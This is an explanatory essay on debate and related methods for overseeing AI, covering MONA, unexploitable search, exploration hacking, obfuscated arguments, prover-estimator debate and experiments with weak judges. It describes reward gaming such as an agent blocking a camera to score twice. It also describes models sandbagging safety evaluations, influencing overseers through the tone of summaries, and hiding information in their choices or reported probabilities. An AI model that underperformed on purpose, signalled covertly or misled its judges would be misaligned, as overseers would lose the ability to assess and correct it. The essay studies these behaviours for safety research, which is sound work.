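In the interview with Liron, recorded around February 2026, Byrnes said that today's language models still get most of their abilities from imitation. Developers then add reinforcement learning, which he described as "sprinkling a little bit of consequentialism on top". He uses "consequentialism" to mean choosing actions for their expected effects on the future.

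Byrnes supported this by comparing how much a model learns at each stage. When it learns to predict text, every word provides a correction. When it learns from results, it may work for a long time and be corrected only on whether the answer was right. He also cited research in which a model without this later training usually produced, within a thousand attempts at a problem, the answer that the trained model found at once. Picking one answer out of a thousand takes about ten bits of information, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, while he credits imitation with hundreds or thousands of bits.

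He added that he doesn't work at an AI company and that outside researchers may not know the companies' best methods. Even if his figures are right, ten bits can matter a lot, because a model that already knows how to do honest work and how to cheat needs only one bit to select between them. Byrnes thought that developers had largely learned to limit the ruthlessness that this training brings. METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol, published about four months later, suggest he was too optimistic.

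Byrnes is much more worried about systems that keep learning far beyond what people know. He asked Liron to imagine a "country of geniuses in a data center", sealed up for a hundred years and inventing new fields of knowledge. They would have no human examples to imitate in those fields, so they would need another way to choose which changes to their thinking to keep. If they kept whatever led to good results, Byrnes expects them to become steadily more ruthless and the kindness they learned from people to fade. If they used some other standard, he expects them to become less intelligent.

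Liron became slightly more hopeful after using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, which was very capable and still did as he asked. He described a common reply to Byrnes, that the friendly part of such a system might stay in control as the rest grew more powerful, like a good driver in a faster car. Byrnes did not expect any sufficiently powerful AI to stay friendly by default, and put the chance of doom at 90% when pressed for a number. He stressed that he has trouble imagining things going well and that this is partly a fact about him. His central guess is that language models cannot learn in this open-ended way at all.

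Judges' verdicts in debates could determine which new ideas to keep. The outcome would then depend on how consistently honesty won. If a rare misleading habit became 1% more common with each round of learning, it would be about 2.7 times as common after 100 rounds and 145 times as common after 500. An equally small advantage for honesty would make the habit rarer. A short period of debate training might leave a model's habits mostly intact, but a long one would strengthen whatever habits the judges tended to reward.

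Byrnes's view still leaves some room for Shah's capability window. He thinks developers can make a model somewhat more capable without making it ruthless if they are very cautious about how much reinforcement learning they add. He doubts this would be enough for the kind of discovery he has in mind, but a debater that only had to check research might need less capability.

### Rewarding approval instead of outcomes

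One way to discourage long schemes is to stop rewarding their results, as myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA) does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns to choose each action to maximise the sum of its present and future rewards, rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + rᵢ₊₂ and so on. Under MONA, it learns to maximise only rᵢ + aᵢ, where rᵢ is the immediate reward and aᵢ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing the action's results. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

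In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent on a grid earns one point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 points with every move. A camera ends the task when it detects a box entering the hole, so the agent should score only once. But if the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can score twice. Even if this takes 20 extra moves, the agent loses only 0.2 points and gains one.

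An agent that plans for the total score learns to block the camera, but an agent trained with MONA does not, because blocking the camera earns no immediate reward and the overseer sees no value in it. When the MONA agent could plan further ahead, it also learned to block the camera.

MONA also helped in the experiments with Gemini. In the coding task, the model trained with MONA had a lower measured score than the one trained the ordinary way, but its programs did better on the hidden tests. In the loan task, its decisions did not depend on nationality. Both kinds of training used the same rewards and differed only in how far ahead the model learned to look.

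The approval must not depend on what happens. In another loan experiment, the researchers based the approval on the decisions of a separate, unchanging copy of the model. The model in training learned to influence that copy through the tone of its summaries, and nationality again affected the decisions.

Even when developers follow this rule, the agent has a reason to influence the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA removes the incentive to control future states and rewards but not the incentive to control the overseer's current approval. A single dishonest answer that pleases the overseer would earn a reward. They recommend combining MONA with scalable oversight, which might detect such answers.

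MONA would be awkward to use inside a debate. Ordinary training uses the final verdict to reward or penalize every earlier statement, so a debater can learn to open with something harmless that sets up a trick three turns later. With MONA, an overseer would instead rate each statement when the debater made it. But a false opening claim may become obvious only after the opponent replies, and the overseer would have to rate it before seeing that reply.

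The methods work better together if a whole debate rates a single step by another system. A research agent might propose an experiment, and two debaters could argue about whether it was worth running. The verdict would provide the approval, and the agent would gain nothing from a scheme that succeeded only later. But the debaters would still be trained to win verdicts, which could teach them to mislead.

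MONA also limits what an agent can discover. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts at first took for a mistake and later called brilliant. An overseer who had to approve each move would probably have rejected it. Farquhar and colleagues accept this limitation for future systems whose strategies people cannot evaluate, though they do not recommend MONA for current ones. Byrnes's warning about less careful competitors applies here, because developers will be tempted to reward outcomes instead if important research depends on steps that no overseer can recognise as useful.

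### Harm hidden among good answers

A reward can also leave an AI free to choose among many equally good answers. In *Unexploitable search* (2025), Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving consider an AI that advises researchers on which experiments to run first. Each piece of advice may be sound, yet the AI could consistently choose advice that draws attention away from something the researchers have missed. It could also hide information for itself in its choices. If it has eight equally good answers to each question, each choice can carry three bits of information, so a thousand choices can carry 3,000.

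This affects debate because a judge usually assesses one answer at a time. Every answer could win its debate honestly while the pattern across them causes harm. The safety case limits the share of bad answers, but this harm could occur without any single answer being bad enough to count as one.

One possible remedy is to make the AI choose at random. Training methods can reward variety, but the AI might earn that reward by changing the names in a program while leaving in the same security flaws. Pfau and Irving propose a game between two AI players, Alice and Bob.

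1. Bob secretly chooses a test that labels some answers as bad.
2. Alice gives an answer without knowing Bob's test.
3. If the test does not label her answer as bad, she wins.
4. If it does, Bob wins only if he can produce an answer that scores about as well and that the test does not label as bad.

Alice cannot safely favour any one kind of answer, because Bob may have chosen a test that catches it. With unlimited computing power, her best strategy is to choose evenly among all the high-scoring answers. Pfau and Irving then assume that every bad answer has a good one near it with a similar score, as it would if someone could remove the flaw without changing much else. If so, at least half of Alice's answers would be good.

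If a single bad answer could cause a disaster, a system that gave bad answers half the time would be useless. The guarantee is more valuable against a plan that needs many coordinated bad answers. If sabotage required a particular choice on each of ten occasions, and Alice made each one independently half the time, the sabotage would succeed about once in 1,024 attempts.

A commenter objected that the game could make a well-behaved AI worse. Bob might choose a test that labelled good answers as bad, so Alice would have to give some bad answers to avoid losing. A co-author replied that most possible tests would concern harmless features, and that an answer bad in several ways would usually score lower. But the co-author doubted that the method could keep the total chance of any bad answer low when the stakes are high.

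The commenter preferred to keep an AI's answers close to what a careful person would write. The author replied that this would hold the AI back once it had passed human ability, and would require a steady supply of new examples from capable people.

Nobody had tested the game when Pfau and Irving proposed it. One of them described a convincing test: train a model to write code with security flaws, train it further on the game, and see whether the flaws become as rare as they were before either round of training. They also warned that Alice and Bob might share an unwanted goal and avoid exploring the answers that would reveal it.

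### When a model avoids what training would reward

The safety case sketch had no defence against exploration hacking. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can do it and what might stop them.

The training method in the study compares several attempts at a task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If eight attempts all score zero, none is above average and the model learns nothing from them. To exploit this deliberately, a model must know that it is in training, be inclined to think strategically about it, find a strategy that would work, act on it, and keep doing so even as training discourages it.

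Jang and colleagues tested the last of these abilities by training a model with 14 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading ones, to do badly on chosen tasks. They then tried to restore its performance with reinforcement learning. On one coding test, a model that was only told to do badly recovered within 100 training steps, while a model trained to do badly still performed badly after more than 500.

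Researchers trained another version of the model to do badly only when it saw signs of a safety evaluation. It passed about 65% of test cases without those signs and about 20% with them. Reinforcement learning did not close the gap. Developers relying on the evaluation would have concluded that the model lacked an ability it had.

Models were less able to resist training when a task gave partial credit. If some attempts pass three checks and others pass five, training can reinforce the better ones even when none fully succeeds. A debate scored only as a win or a loss provides less information. A judge who reported how likely each side was to be right might therefore make exploration hacking harder, though Jang and colleagues did not test debate.

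Several countermeasures worked on these models. Another AI could usually tell from their answers that they were deliberately underperforming, and small random changes to the models' internal numbers partly restored their abilities. Training on examples of good work worked faster, and in one set-up ten steps raised accuracy from 80% to 98%. But the models had learned to discuss their underperformance openly in their reasoning, and the researchers expect models that hide it better to be harder to catch.

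Jang and colleagues also tested whether leading models would do this without special training. They gave 12 models a biology test and left files in their working environment about the training process and the consequences of doing well. An AI judge classified 23.3% of the attempts as exploration hacking when the files contained the most information, and 17.9% when they contained the least. In separate tests where the models were told only that they were in training, such behaviour was rare. Many models reasoned about their situation but did not act on it.

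This is stronger evidence that a capable system can work out what would serve an aim than that training gives it a lasting aim. The researchers wrote the scenarios to give the models a reason to resist, for example by telling them that high scores would lead to shutdown or retraining. They conclude that the models could already form such plans but showed little tendency to carry them out unprompted.

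The quickest countermeasure would be hard to use on a strong debater because someone has to provide examples of good work, and in the debates that matter most, people may not know what the best honest argument looks like. Jang and colleagues suggest using examples from weaker, trusted models or from easier tasks. They restored the coding model with examples from a smaller model, but they selected those examples by running tests on the code, and arguments about an open research question could not be checked that way.

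## Whether an honest debater can prove that an argument is false

Even if training makes the two debaters real opponents who aim only to win the current debate, debate works only if the honest one can win. Obfuscated arguments, which contain mistakes that neither side can find, could prevent that. Researchers found such arguments in debates between people and have since looked for rules that let the honest side win despite them.

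### Trials with human debaters

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on trials in which human debaters argued before human judges about physics problems that were too hard for the judges. To qualify, a judge had to answer five critical reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong.

Dishonest debaters used several familiar tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to counter each one. Some debaters avoided the weak parts of their case, so the new rules made both sides list their claims and continue the debate on one disputed claim. Others made claims that were accurate individually but misleading together, so the rules let the opponent dispute whether the claims supported the answer.

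Probability claims needed a different kind of scoring. If something has a 98% chance of being true and a liar puts it at 99.99%, the liar will look better than an honest debater 98% of the time. The researchers therefore scored debaters on the accuracy of their probabilities, which heavily penalizes the rare large error.

A dishonest debater could say something vague and later choose whichever meaning suited it. To prevent this, the researchers introduced cross-examination, the method Shah described of questioning a copy of a debater. The debaters in the trials were people, who can't be copied, so a teammate who had read only the earlier part of the debate answered instead. A dishonest debater then had to settle the details of its argument in advance or risk contradicting itself.

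Cross-examination did not help when a dishonest debater had settled every detail of a false argument and nobody could find the mistake. All copies of that debater would give the same answers, so the opponent would have no contradiction to show the judge. Barnes and Christiano had no solution to this problem.

### A thousand steps and one mistake

Suppose a dishonest debater gives an argument that works only if all 1,000 of its steps are true. One step is false, and neither debater can tell which. The honest debater knows for other reasons that the conclusion is wrong, but it can say only that each step has a 0.1% chance of being the false one. If it picks a step at random for the judge to check, it exposes the mistake one time in a thousand. The judge would have to check 500 different steps to have an even chance of finding the mistake.

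Now suppose the 1,000-step argument is correct and the opponent is the liar. The liar can also say that there is a mistake but that it doesn't know where. The judge sees nearly the same debate in both cases, because every step checked in the correct argument is sound and so is almost every step checked in the false one.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a huge number from cryptography. A quick test shows that it is not prime without revealing its factors. A liar who claims that it has no factors can choose a number X and say that there are none below X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false. An opponent who could always tell which one to attack could find a factor by repeated halving, but nobody knows a practical way to find one.

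They do not think this lie would succeed. The honest debater could explain that factoring is much harder than testing for primes, so the failure to find a factor proves very little. The danger comes from arguments whose flaws are harder to identify.

They also give a recipe from formal logic for defending a false claim F. The liar picks an unrelated statement C that has a 50% chance of being true, then claims both "C implies F" and "if C implies F, then F", which together prove F. The first claim is false if C is true, and the second is false if C is false. The liar does not know whether C is true, so it does not know which claim is false. It can split each claim in the same way, using a new statement each time. After ten rounds it has 1,024 claims, exactly one of which is false.

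The physics arguments looked more natural. The liar repeatedly chose a relevant claim that would be true if its answer were right and would have about an even chance of being true if its answer were wrong. Barnes and Christiano could build such arguments for every physics question they had been studying, including one about icebergs and one about a ball on a string. They saw no easy way to find the flaw without reading every claim.

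Honest arguments were no simpler. Two of them had about 30 claims each with less than half of the argument written out. The two sides' probabilities for the final claims differed by at most about four percentage points, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure to favour the honest side.

This evidence comes from a small group of people working on one kind of problem. Barnes said they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. The tactic was less clearly useful in freer debates, where dishonest debaters had many other tactics. But Barnes suggested that AI models might be better than people at building such arguments.

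The problem undermines the 2018 complexity result, because only debaters with unlimited computing power could always search every step and find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano concluded that with realistic debaters, the judge can essentially trust an argument only if it is small enough for the debaters to check in full, or robust enough that it would take many mistakes to make it fail. Later researchers have built protocols around each kind of argument.

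### Writing out the whole argument

A reader of Barnes and Christiano's post suggested that each debater write out a complete argument in advance, so that the opponent could quote any passage and demand support for it. Barnes agreed that this would work, but only for arguments short enough to write out. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) proved how well this kind of debate can work. The simplest version has three steps.

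1. One debater gives an answer and writes out every step of the work behind it.
2. The other names a step that it says is wrong, along with the earlier steps on which that step depends.
3. The judge reads only those steps and decides whether the disputed one is correct.

If the argument has 1,000 steps, the honest opponent checks all of them and the judge checks one. The dishonest debater cannot hide a mistake by making the argument complicated, because each step must be something a person could judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that the debaters can accurately predict what a person would say about any step, so the opponent can find the false step without asking a person.

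The protocol is called doubly efficient because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. Let *T* be the number of steps needed to answer the question. The honest debater needs time O(*T* log *T*) (O means "up to a constant factor"), and the judge assesses O(1) steps, a number that does not grow with *T*. For a million-step computation, log *T* is about 20, so the honest debater does roughly 20 million units of work.

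Let V = 1 mean that the judge accepts the first debater's claim. If the claim is true, an honest first debater has a strategy for which Pr[V = 1] = 1. If the claim is false, an honest second debater has a strategy for which Pr[V = 1] = 0. Both strategies work against every opponent, including one with unlimited computing power. A liar can be far more capable than the honest debater and still lose, because it cannot make a false step true.

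Brown-Cohen and colleagues also considered steps whose correctness people may disagree about. Their example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. At one step, a debater must decide whether a study has a clear methodological flaw. The debater might predict that 75% of people would say yes. If its opponent disputes this, the judge polls people about that study and compares the result with the prediction.

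Small errors in such predictions must not change the final answer much. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number *K*. If the chance of a yes on each judgement changes by at most δ, the chance that the final answer is yes must change by less than *K*δ. The average answer to a survey easily meets this condition, but whether the number of yes answers is odd or even does not, because changing one answer reverses the result.

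When judgements vary, the honest side wins at least 60% of the time, and repeated debates can raise that figure. The number of human judgements needed grows with *K*² but does not depend on the length of the argument. With *K* = 1, the protocol's formula requires about 20 million judgements to settle one disputed step. Such proofs often use generous constants, so a practical version might need far fewer.

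A greater limitation is that somebody must be able to write the argument down. The opponent has to go through every step, so the protocol saves the judge's time but not the debaters'. Doubly-efficient debate would not help if an AI reached a correct conclusion through a short chain of reasoning that made sense only to the AI, and the same argument in human terms were too long for any computer to produce.

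A debater may also be able to pursue another goal while winning honestly. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, studied the version with varying judgements. The judge has to tolerate small errors in the reported probabilities, up to about 0.17 percentage points when *K* = 1. A debater that believes a probability is 75% could therefore report 75.1% or 74.9%, and use the choice to convey something unrelated to the question. Each report conveys very little information, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues propose checking for errors that persist over several rounds, which would limit this method but would not rule out others.

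### Making the liar find the mistake

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to debates that follow one path through an argument too long to write out. In its version, one debater, the prover, defends an answer, and the other, the estimator, only says how likely each claim is to be true.

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives the probability that the answer is yes.
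2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into smaller ones.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the smaller claims, including how likely they are to be true together.
4. The protocol works out what these probabilities imply for the larger claim. If they differ from the estimator's earlier figure in the direction the prover predicted, the prover gains in proportion to the difference. If they differ in the other direction, it loses.
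5. The prover chooses one of the smaller claims, and the debaters repeat steps 2 to 4 with that claim.
6. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim, and the prover gains or loses according to how far the estimator's probability was from the verdict.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The prover also receives a small reward at the start if its answer matches one drawn at random using the estimator's first probability.

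In the false argument with 1,000 steps, the estimator can say that the conclusion is almost certainly false, that exactly one step is wrong, and that each step has a 99.9% chance of being true. These statements are consistent, so the prover gains nothing by comparing them. The prover has to find a step for which 99.9% is badly wrong. A step picked at random will almost certainly be true, so the estimate for it will be off by only 0.1 percentage points.

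In the original form of debate, the honest side loses if nobody can find the mistake in an argument. In prover-estimator debate, the prover loses in that case because it has to point to an error. The estimator only needs a reasonable sense of how uncertain to be.

An honest prover faces the same difficulty. Even if all 1,000 steps are true, a dishonest estimator can claim that one of them is false and give each a 99.9% probability of being true. The honest prover can gain no more from any step than a dishonest prover could. The protocol does not distinguish the honest argument from the dishonest one, so it rejects both. An honest prover has to find another argument for its conclusion, one that does not depend on every step being right.

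### The stability condition

Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the arguments that an honest prover can use. Let *z* be the correct answers to the smaller claims, and let *M* be the rule that combines them into an answer to the larger one. Replace *z* with possibly mistaken answers *z*′, each of which has at most a probability ε of being wrong. The argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε,

Pr[*M*(*z*′) ≠ *M*(*z*)] ≤ ρε.

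The number ρ therefore limits how much an error can grow when the smaller claims are combined. The errors may be related, so the condition covers an estimator whose uncertainty is distributed in the most damaging way.

Suppose the claim that a drug works is accepted as true only if most published studies support it, and two-thirds do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. To call the conclusion certainly false, an estimator must therefore underestimate at least one favourable study's probability of being correct by 25 percentage points, which gives ρ = 4. If only 50 out of 99 studies are favourable, one bad study reverses the result. The estimator can then call the conclusion false by underestimating each favourable study's probability by only two percentage points, which gives ρ = 50.

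The difference grows with every round. Suppose each claim divides into ten smaller ones, so three rounds produce 1,000 final claims, and all of them are true. A dishonest estimator assigns the main claim a probability of zero and tries to keep its later errors as small as possible.

| Rule for the ten smaller claims | ρ | Smallest possible error after one round | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
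| At least six must be true | 2 | 50 points | 12.5 points |
| All ten must be true | 10 | 10 points | 0.1 points |

Under the first rule, the honest prover can follow the largest error at each round and finish with a claim to which the estimator has given a probability of 87.5% or less. The person judging that claim finds it true, and the estimator is penalized for the difference. Under the second rule, the estimator can give the final claim a probability of 99.9% and receive almost no penalty. To make up for the shrinking errors, the protocol multiplies the available reward by ρ at every round.

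### What the theorem guarantees

Over *d* rounds, an honest prover with stable arguments that it can fully answer has an expected payoff of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, whatever the estimator does. For any prover, including a dishonest one that uses unstable arguments, there is an estimator that limits its average payoff to at most Pr[correct]/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η, where Pr[correct] is the share of questions the prover answers correctly and η is a margin that the estimator can shrink by doing more computation. A prover that is right 90% of the time can therefore get at most 90% of the honest prover's guaranteed payoff, plus the margin.

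Training on this reward should favour correct answers, but the guarantee holds only on average, so the judge may not be able to identify the right answer in a particular debate. The conditions are also strict. With ρ = 2 and three rounds, guaranteeing more than 95% correct answers requires the prover to have arguments it can fully answer for all but about one question in 1,600, and stable arguments for all but the same share.

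The estimator may need much more computing power than the prover. In the proof, each extra claim in a split multiplies the estimator's work by about eight, so ten claims multiply it by about a billion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that each split contains a small, fixed number of claims. This assumption limits how far the estimator's work can exceed the prover's, which is why they describe the two sides' efforts as comparable.

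The paper also proves only that a good estimator exists. Its construction starts with a poor estimator and repeatedly corrects it by comparing its probabilities with the truth. Nobody could run this procedure, because it needs the answers that the debate is supposed to find. Training would have to reach a similar result in some other way. The guarantee assumes that the prover settles on a strategy and the estimator then finds the best reply, so the paper recommends training the estimator several times for each change to the prover.

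The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper contained an error. Three researchers who later joined as authors found it and repaired the proof by changing the definition of stability. The corrected version dates from July 2026. Barnes had commented on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a post that introduced the protocol. She was impressed by the technical work but did not think it should greatly change anyone's view of how serious obfuscated arguments are. Her judgement seems fair, since the protocol prevents an obfuscated argument from winning but cannot recognise a true argument with the same structure.

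### Refusing fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. The first debater splits its claim into smaller ones and says which of them are true. The second calculates ρ, a measure of how easily mistakes in those answers could change the result. If ρ is above an agreed limit, the first debater loses immediately. Otherwise, the second picks one of the smaller claims at random, giving more weight to those that matter more, and the debate continues with that claim until a person can judge it.

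Suppose the first debater is lying about the main claim and says in every round that all ten smaller claims are true, though only six need to be true for the larger claim to hold. When the larger claim is false, at least five of the ten must be false, so a random choice finds a false one at least half the time. Three rounds of random choices therefore end at a false claim at least one time in eight, and after 35 debates the chance of catching the liar is about 99%. If all ten claims had to be true, only one of the 1,000 possible final claims might be false, and a 99% chance of catching the liar would take about 4,600 debates.

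In general, one debate exposes a lie with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, for every question and every strategy the liar might use. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, which should make the protocol easier to train than one in which the estimator must adapt to a particular prover.

The second debater needs only to understand how the smaller claims combine and to choose among them with the right probabilities. It does not have to know whether any of them is true, so its task is much easier than the one in the 2018 protocol, where the honest side had to know which part of the argument was wrong.

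Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better on these arguments if it can use human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers. Any such protocol that reliably catches a lie needs a number of judgements that grows in proportion to ρᵈ. This count includes the judgements that an honest debater predicts for itself, and the limit applies even if that debater sees the whole argument and helps the judge. A cleverer honest debater cannot get around the limit by reasoning harder about the same answers. It would need some knowledge of how people reach their judgements, or some further pattern in the judgements to exploit.

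Stable arguments may not always need a second debater. Li and colleagues describe a method by Chen, Kalai and Xi, also from 2026, in which a single AI proves its answer to a checker. One version works when the result would stay the same even if a small share of the human judgements were wrong. Unlike debate, it requires the whole procedure to be fixed at the start.

### Which side gains from greater ability

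These results make very different assumptions about how capable the two sides are.

| Protocol | What the honest side needs | What the liar may have | Arguments it can handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original debate (2018) | Unlimited computing power | Unlimited computing power | Too long for anyone to write out |
| Doubly-efficient debate | Enough to write or check the whole argument | Unlimited computing power | Written out in full, in steps a person can judge |
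| Prover-estimator debate | As prover, answers to all its smaller claims; as estimator, more computing power than the prover | As estimator, unlimited computing power; as prover, less than the estimator | Stable |
| Li and colleagues' protocol | As first debater, answers to all its smaller claims; as second, the ability to measure stability | Unlimited computing power | Stable |

Greater ability helps an honest debater in every protocol, because it lets the debater write out longer arguments, answer harder questions and look for a stable argument when the obvious one is fragile. It doesn't help a dishonest debater in doubly-efficient debate or in Li and colleagues' protocol, provided the honest debater meets the stated conditions. In prover-estimator debate, a more capable dishonest prover requires a more capable estimator. In debates without such rules, greater ability could help both sides,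 since it might let a dishonest debater hide its mistakes better.

None of these results requires a debater that uses concepts no human has. An AI that reads faster or checks more patiently than people could take either side in a doubly-efficient debate. Such concepts matter when a debater relies on them to know something and has to justify it to a judge who lacks them. Barnes and Christiano noticed this difficulty even with human experts, who can often be 90% sure of something but unable to write an argument for it that a layperson could check step by step. Their confidence may come from ideas the layperson does not have, or from a feel for the subject developed over years of practice.

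A debater who can see that a conclusion is false must still attack it in the judge's terms, where its own knowledge may not help it find the mistake. A more capable debater may have more of this knowledge without being any better at explaining it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that debaters could handle precise arguments, such as mathematical proofs, in Lean and use prover-estimator debate for conclusions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

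Much of the research that debate might supervise belongs to neither of these two kinds. A claim that a training method makes an AI safe might rest on a dozen uncertain assumptions, all of them necessary. Nobody can prove these assumptions in Lean, and the argument is not stable. Buhl and colleagues say their safety case needs a solution to obfuscated arguments, but nobody has found one that works for arguments like this one.

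## What experiments show about strong debaters and weak judges

The proofs concern debaters that play the best available strategy. In experiments, researchers have to make real debaters stronger than the judge, and the results depend on how they do it. Some let the debaters read a text that the judge cannot see. Others pair a capable AI model with a weaker judge, or train the debaters to win.

### Why researchers compare debate with consultancy

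A judge might do better after a debate just because someone has explained the question. To find out what an opponent adds, researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge can ask it questions. *Debate helps supervise unreliable experts* (Michael et al., 2023) introduced this comparison. Consultancy resembles ordinary training on human ratings, where a model learns to give answers that people rate highly and no opponent disputes them.

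Researchers have often made the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews experiments of this kind, in which human and AI judges were less accurate after consultancy than after debate. Human consultants caused many of the judges' mistakes by obscuring the relevant evidence.

Assigning the consultant the wrong answer half the time makes consultancy easy to beat, because a judge who believed every consultant would be right only 50% of the time. If the consultant could choose its own answer and chose correctly 90% of the time, the same judge would be right 90% of the time. Researchers call this fairer version open consultancy. The harsher version still shows how a judge copes with an adviser who often lies, but if debate beats it, that may show only that an AI forced to lie gives bad advice.

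### Measuring the gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight changes as the overseer falls further behind. They used Elo ratings, which chess players use to predict results. If a judge has rating J and the debaters have rating D, the judge's predicted chance of success is

p = 1/(1 + 10^((D − J)/400)).

Engels and colleagues gave each model one rating as a judge and another as a debater. A judge has a 50% chance of winning against a debater with an equal rating, and about a 9% chance against one rated 400 points higher. The researchers then compared both ratings with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models, to see how much general ability helped in each role.

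The debaters argued for opposite answers over three rounds, using 20 questions from each of four collections. On three of the four, more capable models were better judges. The debaters' rating barely changed as their capability increased, so more capable debaters did not fool the judge more often. Engels and colleagues found this promising. But it also suggests that stronger debaters did not help the judge, although debate is supposed to let the judge benefit from their ability.

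They also estimated the chance of success when a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises a stronger one still, up to a system 400 points above the first overseer in general ability. Every stage has to succeed. With the best number of stages, their estimates were 51.7% for debate, 10.0% for finding malicious code and 9.4% for stopping an AI from escaping in a role-playing game.

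Debate's lead here is misleading. Engels and colleagues point out that a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time, while a random player would almost never win the other games. So at a gap of 400 points, debate would give the judge hardly any advantage over guessing. That estimate also extends their fitted lines beyond the data, because the general ratings of the models they used ranged from 1,103 to 1,377, a difference of only 274 points. The strongest model was a version of GPT-4o from early 2025, which later models have far surpassed.

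### Debaters that have read the text

Most early experiments gave the debaters an information advantage by using questions about long passages that the judge could not read. Debates of one or two turns did not significantly help the judge. Michael and colleagues then found that longer debates between people worked better than consultancy, but debates between copies of GPT-4 did not.

Akbir Khan and colleagues overturned that negative result for AI debaters in *Debating with more persuasive LLMs leads to more truthful answers* (2024). Debates between stronger models helped weaker models and people answer questions about a passage they couldn't see, and making the debaters more persuasive made these judges more accurate. This was hopeful because more persuasive debaters could easily have made the judges less accurate.

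The advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage too. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, infer from this that some of the benefit came from finding evidence rather than from checking arguments better. A debater who quotes the decisive sentence from a story the judge can't see, like the MNIST debaters, doesn't need to be more intelligent than the judge.

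*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), a Google DeepMind paper, extended the comparison to mathematics, programming, logic and questions about images. When the debaters had no text that was hidden from the judge, debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller, and debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer the question directly. Later work has confirmed that the benefit is uneven and has begun to explain why.

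### Debaters that are better at the task

Elasky and colleagues gave the judge the same information as the debaters. One AI model, the proposer, answered a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and another copy of the model, the critic, was free to agree or disagree. A weaker model, which could see the whole problem and the proposed answer, then judged whether the answer was correct. They compared this form of debate with open consultancy, so neither method required an AI to defend an answer it thought was wrong.

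The gains below are in percentage points on a score that weights recognising correct answers and recognising wrong ones equally, so a judge that approves every answer scores badly.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Debater's success alone | Judge's success alone | Gain over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
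| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

The debater was better at the task in every pair, but debate helped in only three. Among the programming pairs, the one with the widest gap gained nothing. (The first pair's gain also fell to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions.)

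The critic's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones predicted the results better. Debate helped when the critic was better at this than the judge and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic was no better at it than the judge, and the judge checked less once it had a critic. When gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict, it had worked through the problem itself 82% of the time after consultancy and 31% of the time after debate.

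This refines the claim that debaters need an advantage over the judge. The critic has to be better at spotting errors, and being better at solving problems is not enough. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairs cannot establish a general rule. In a June rewrite that adds a test in mathematics, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), they put the condition differently, saying that the judge itself has to be above some threshold of ability.

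*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a method in which two AIs work through their differences and try to agree. The weakest judge did 6.3% better on average with the cooperative method, while two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% better with debate. These figures come from a single pair of models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. A weak judge may find it easier to check an agreed answer than to decide between two clever arguments, but cooperation removes the rivalry that is supposed to expose lies.

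### Human judges who start with the wrong belief

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on contested factual claims, using human and AI judges who already held either mainstream or sceptical beliefs. The researchers assigned each AI debater a side, gave it reference sources and told it to mark the evidence it used. Debate helped the judges assess the claims.

Carro, Mester and colleagues built on that design in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Across their experiments, 507 people judged questions about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms made from mirror-image molecules). About half of the participants began with a false general belief about their topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated in three turns of up to 100 words each.

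Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. After consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The two groups began about ten points apart, so comparing their improvements overstates debate's advantage. Judges who heard a debate ended about nine points more accurate than those in the consultancy group, but were still wrong more than four times in ten.

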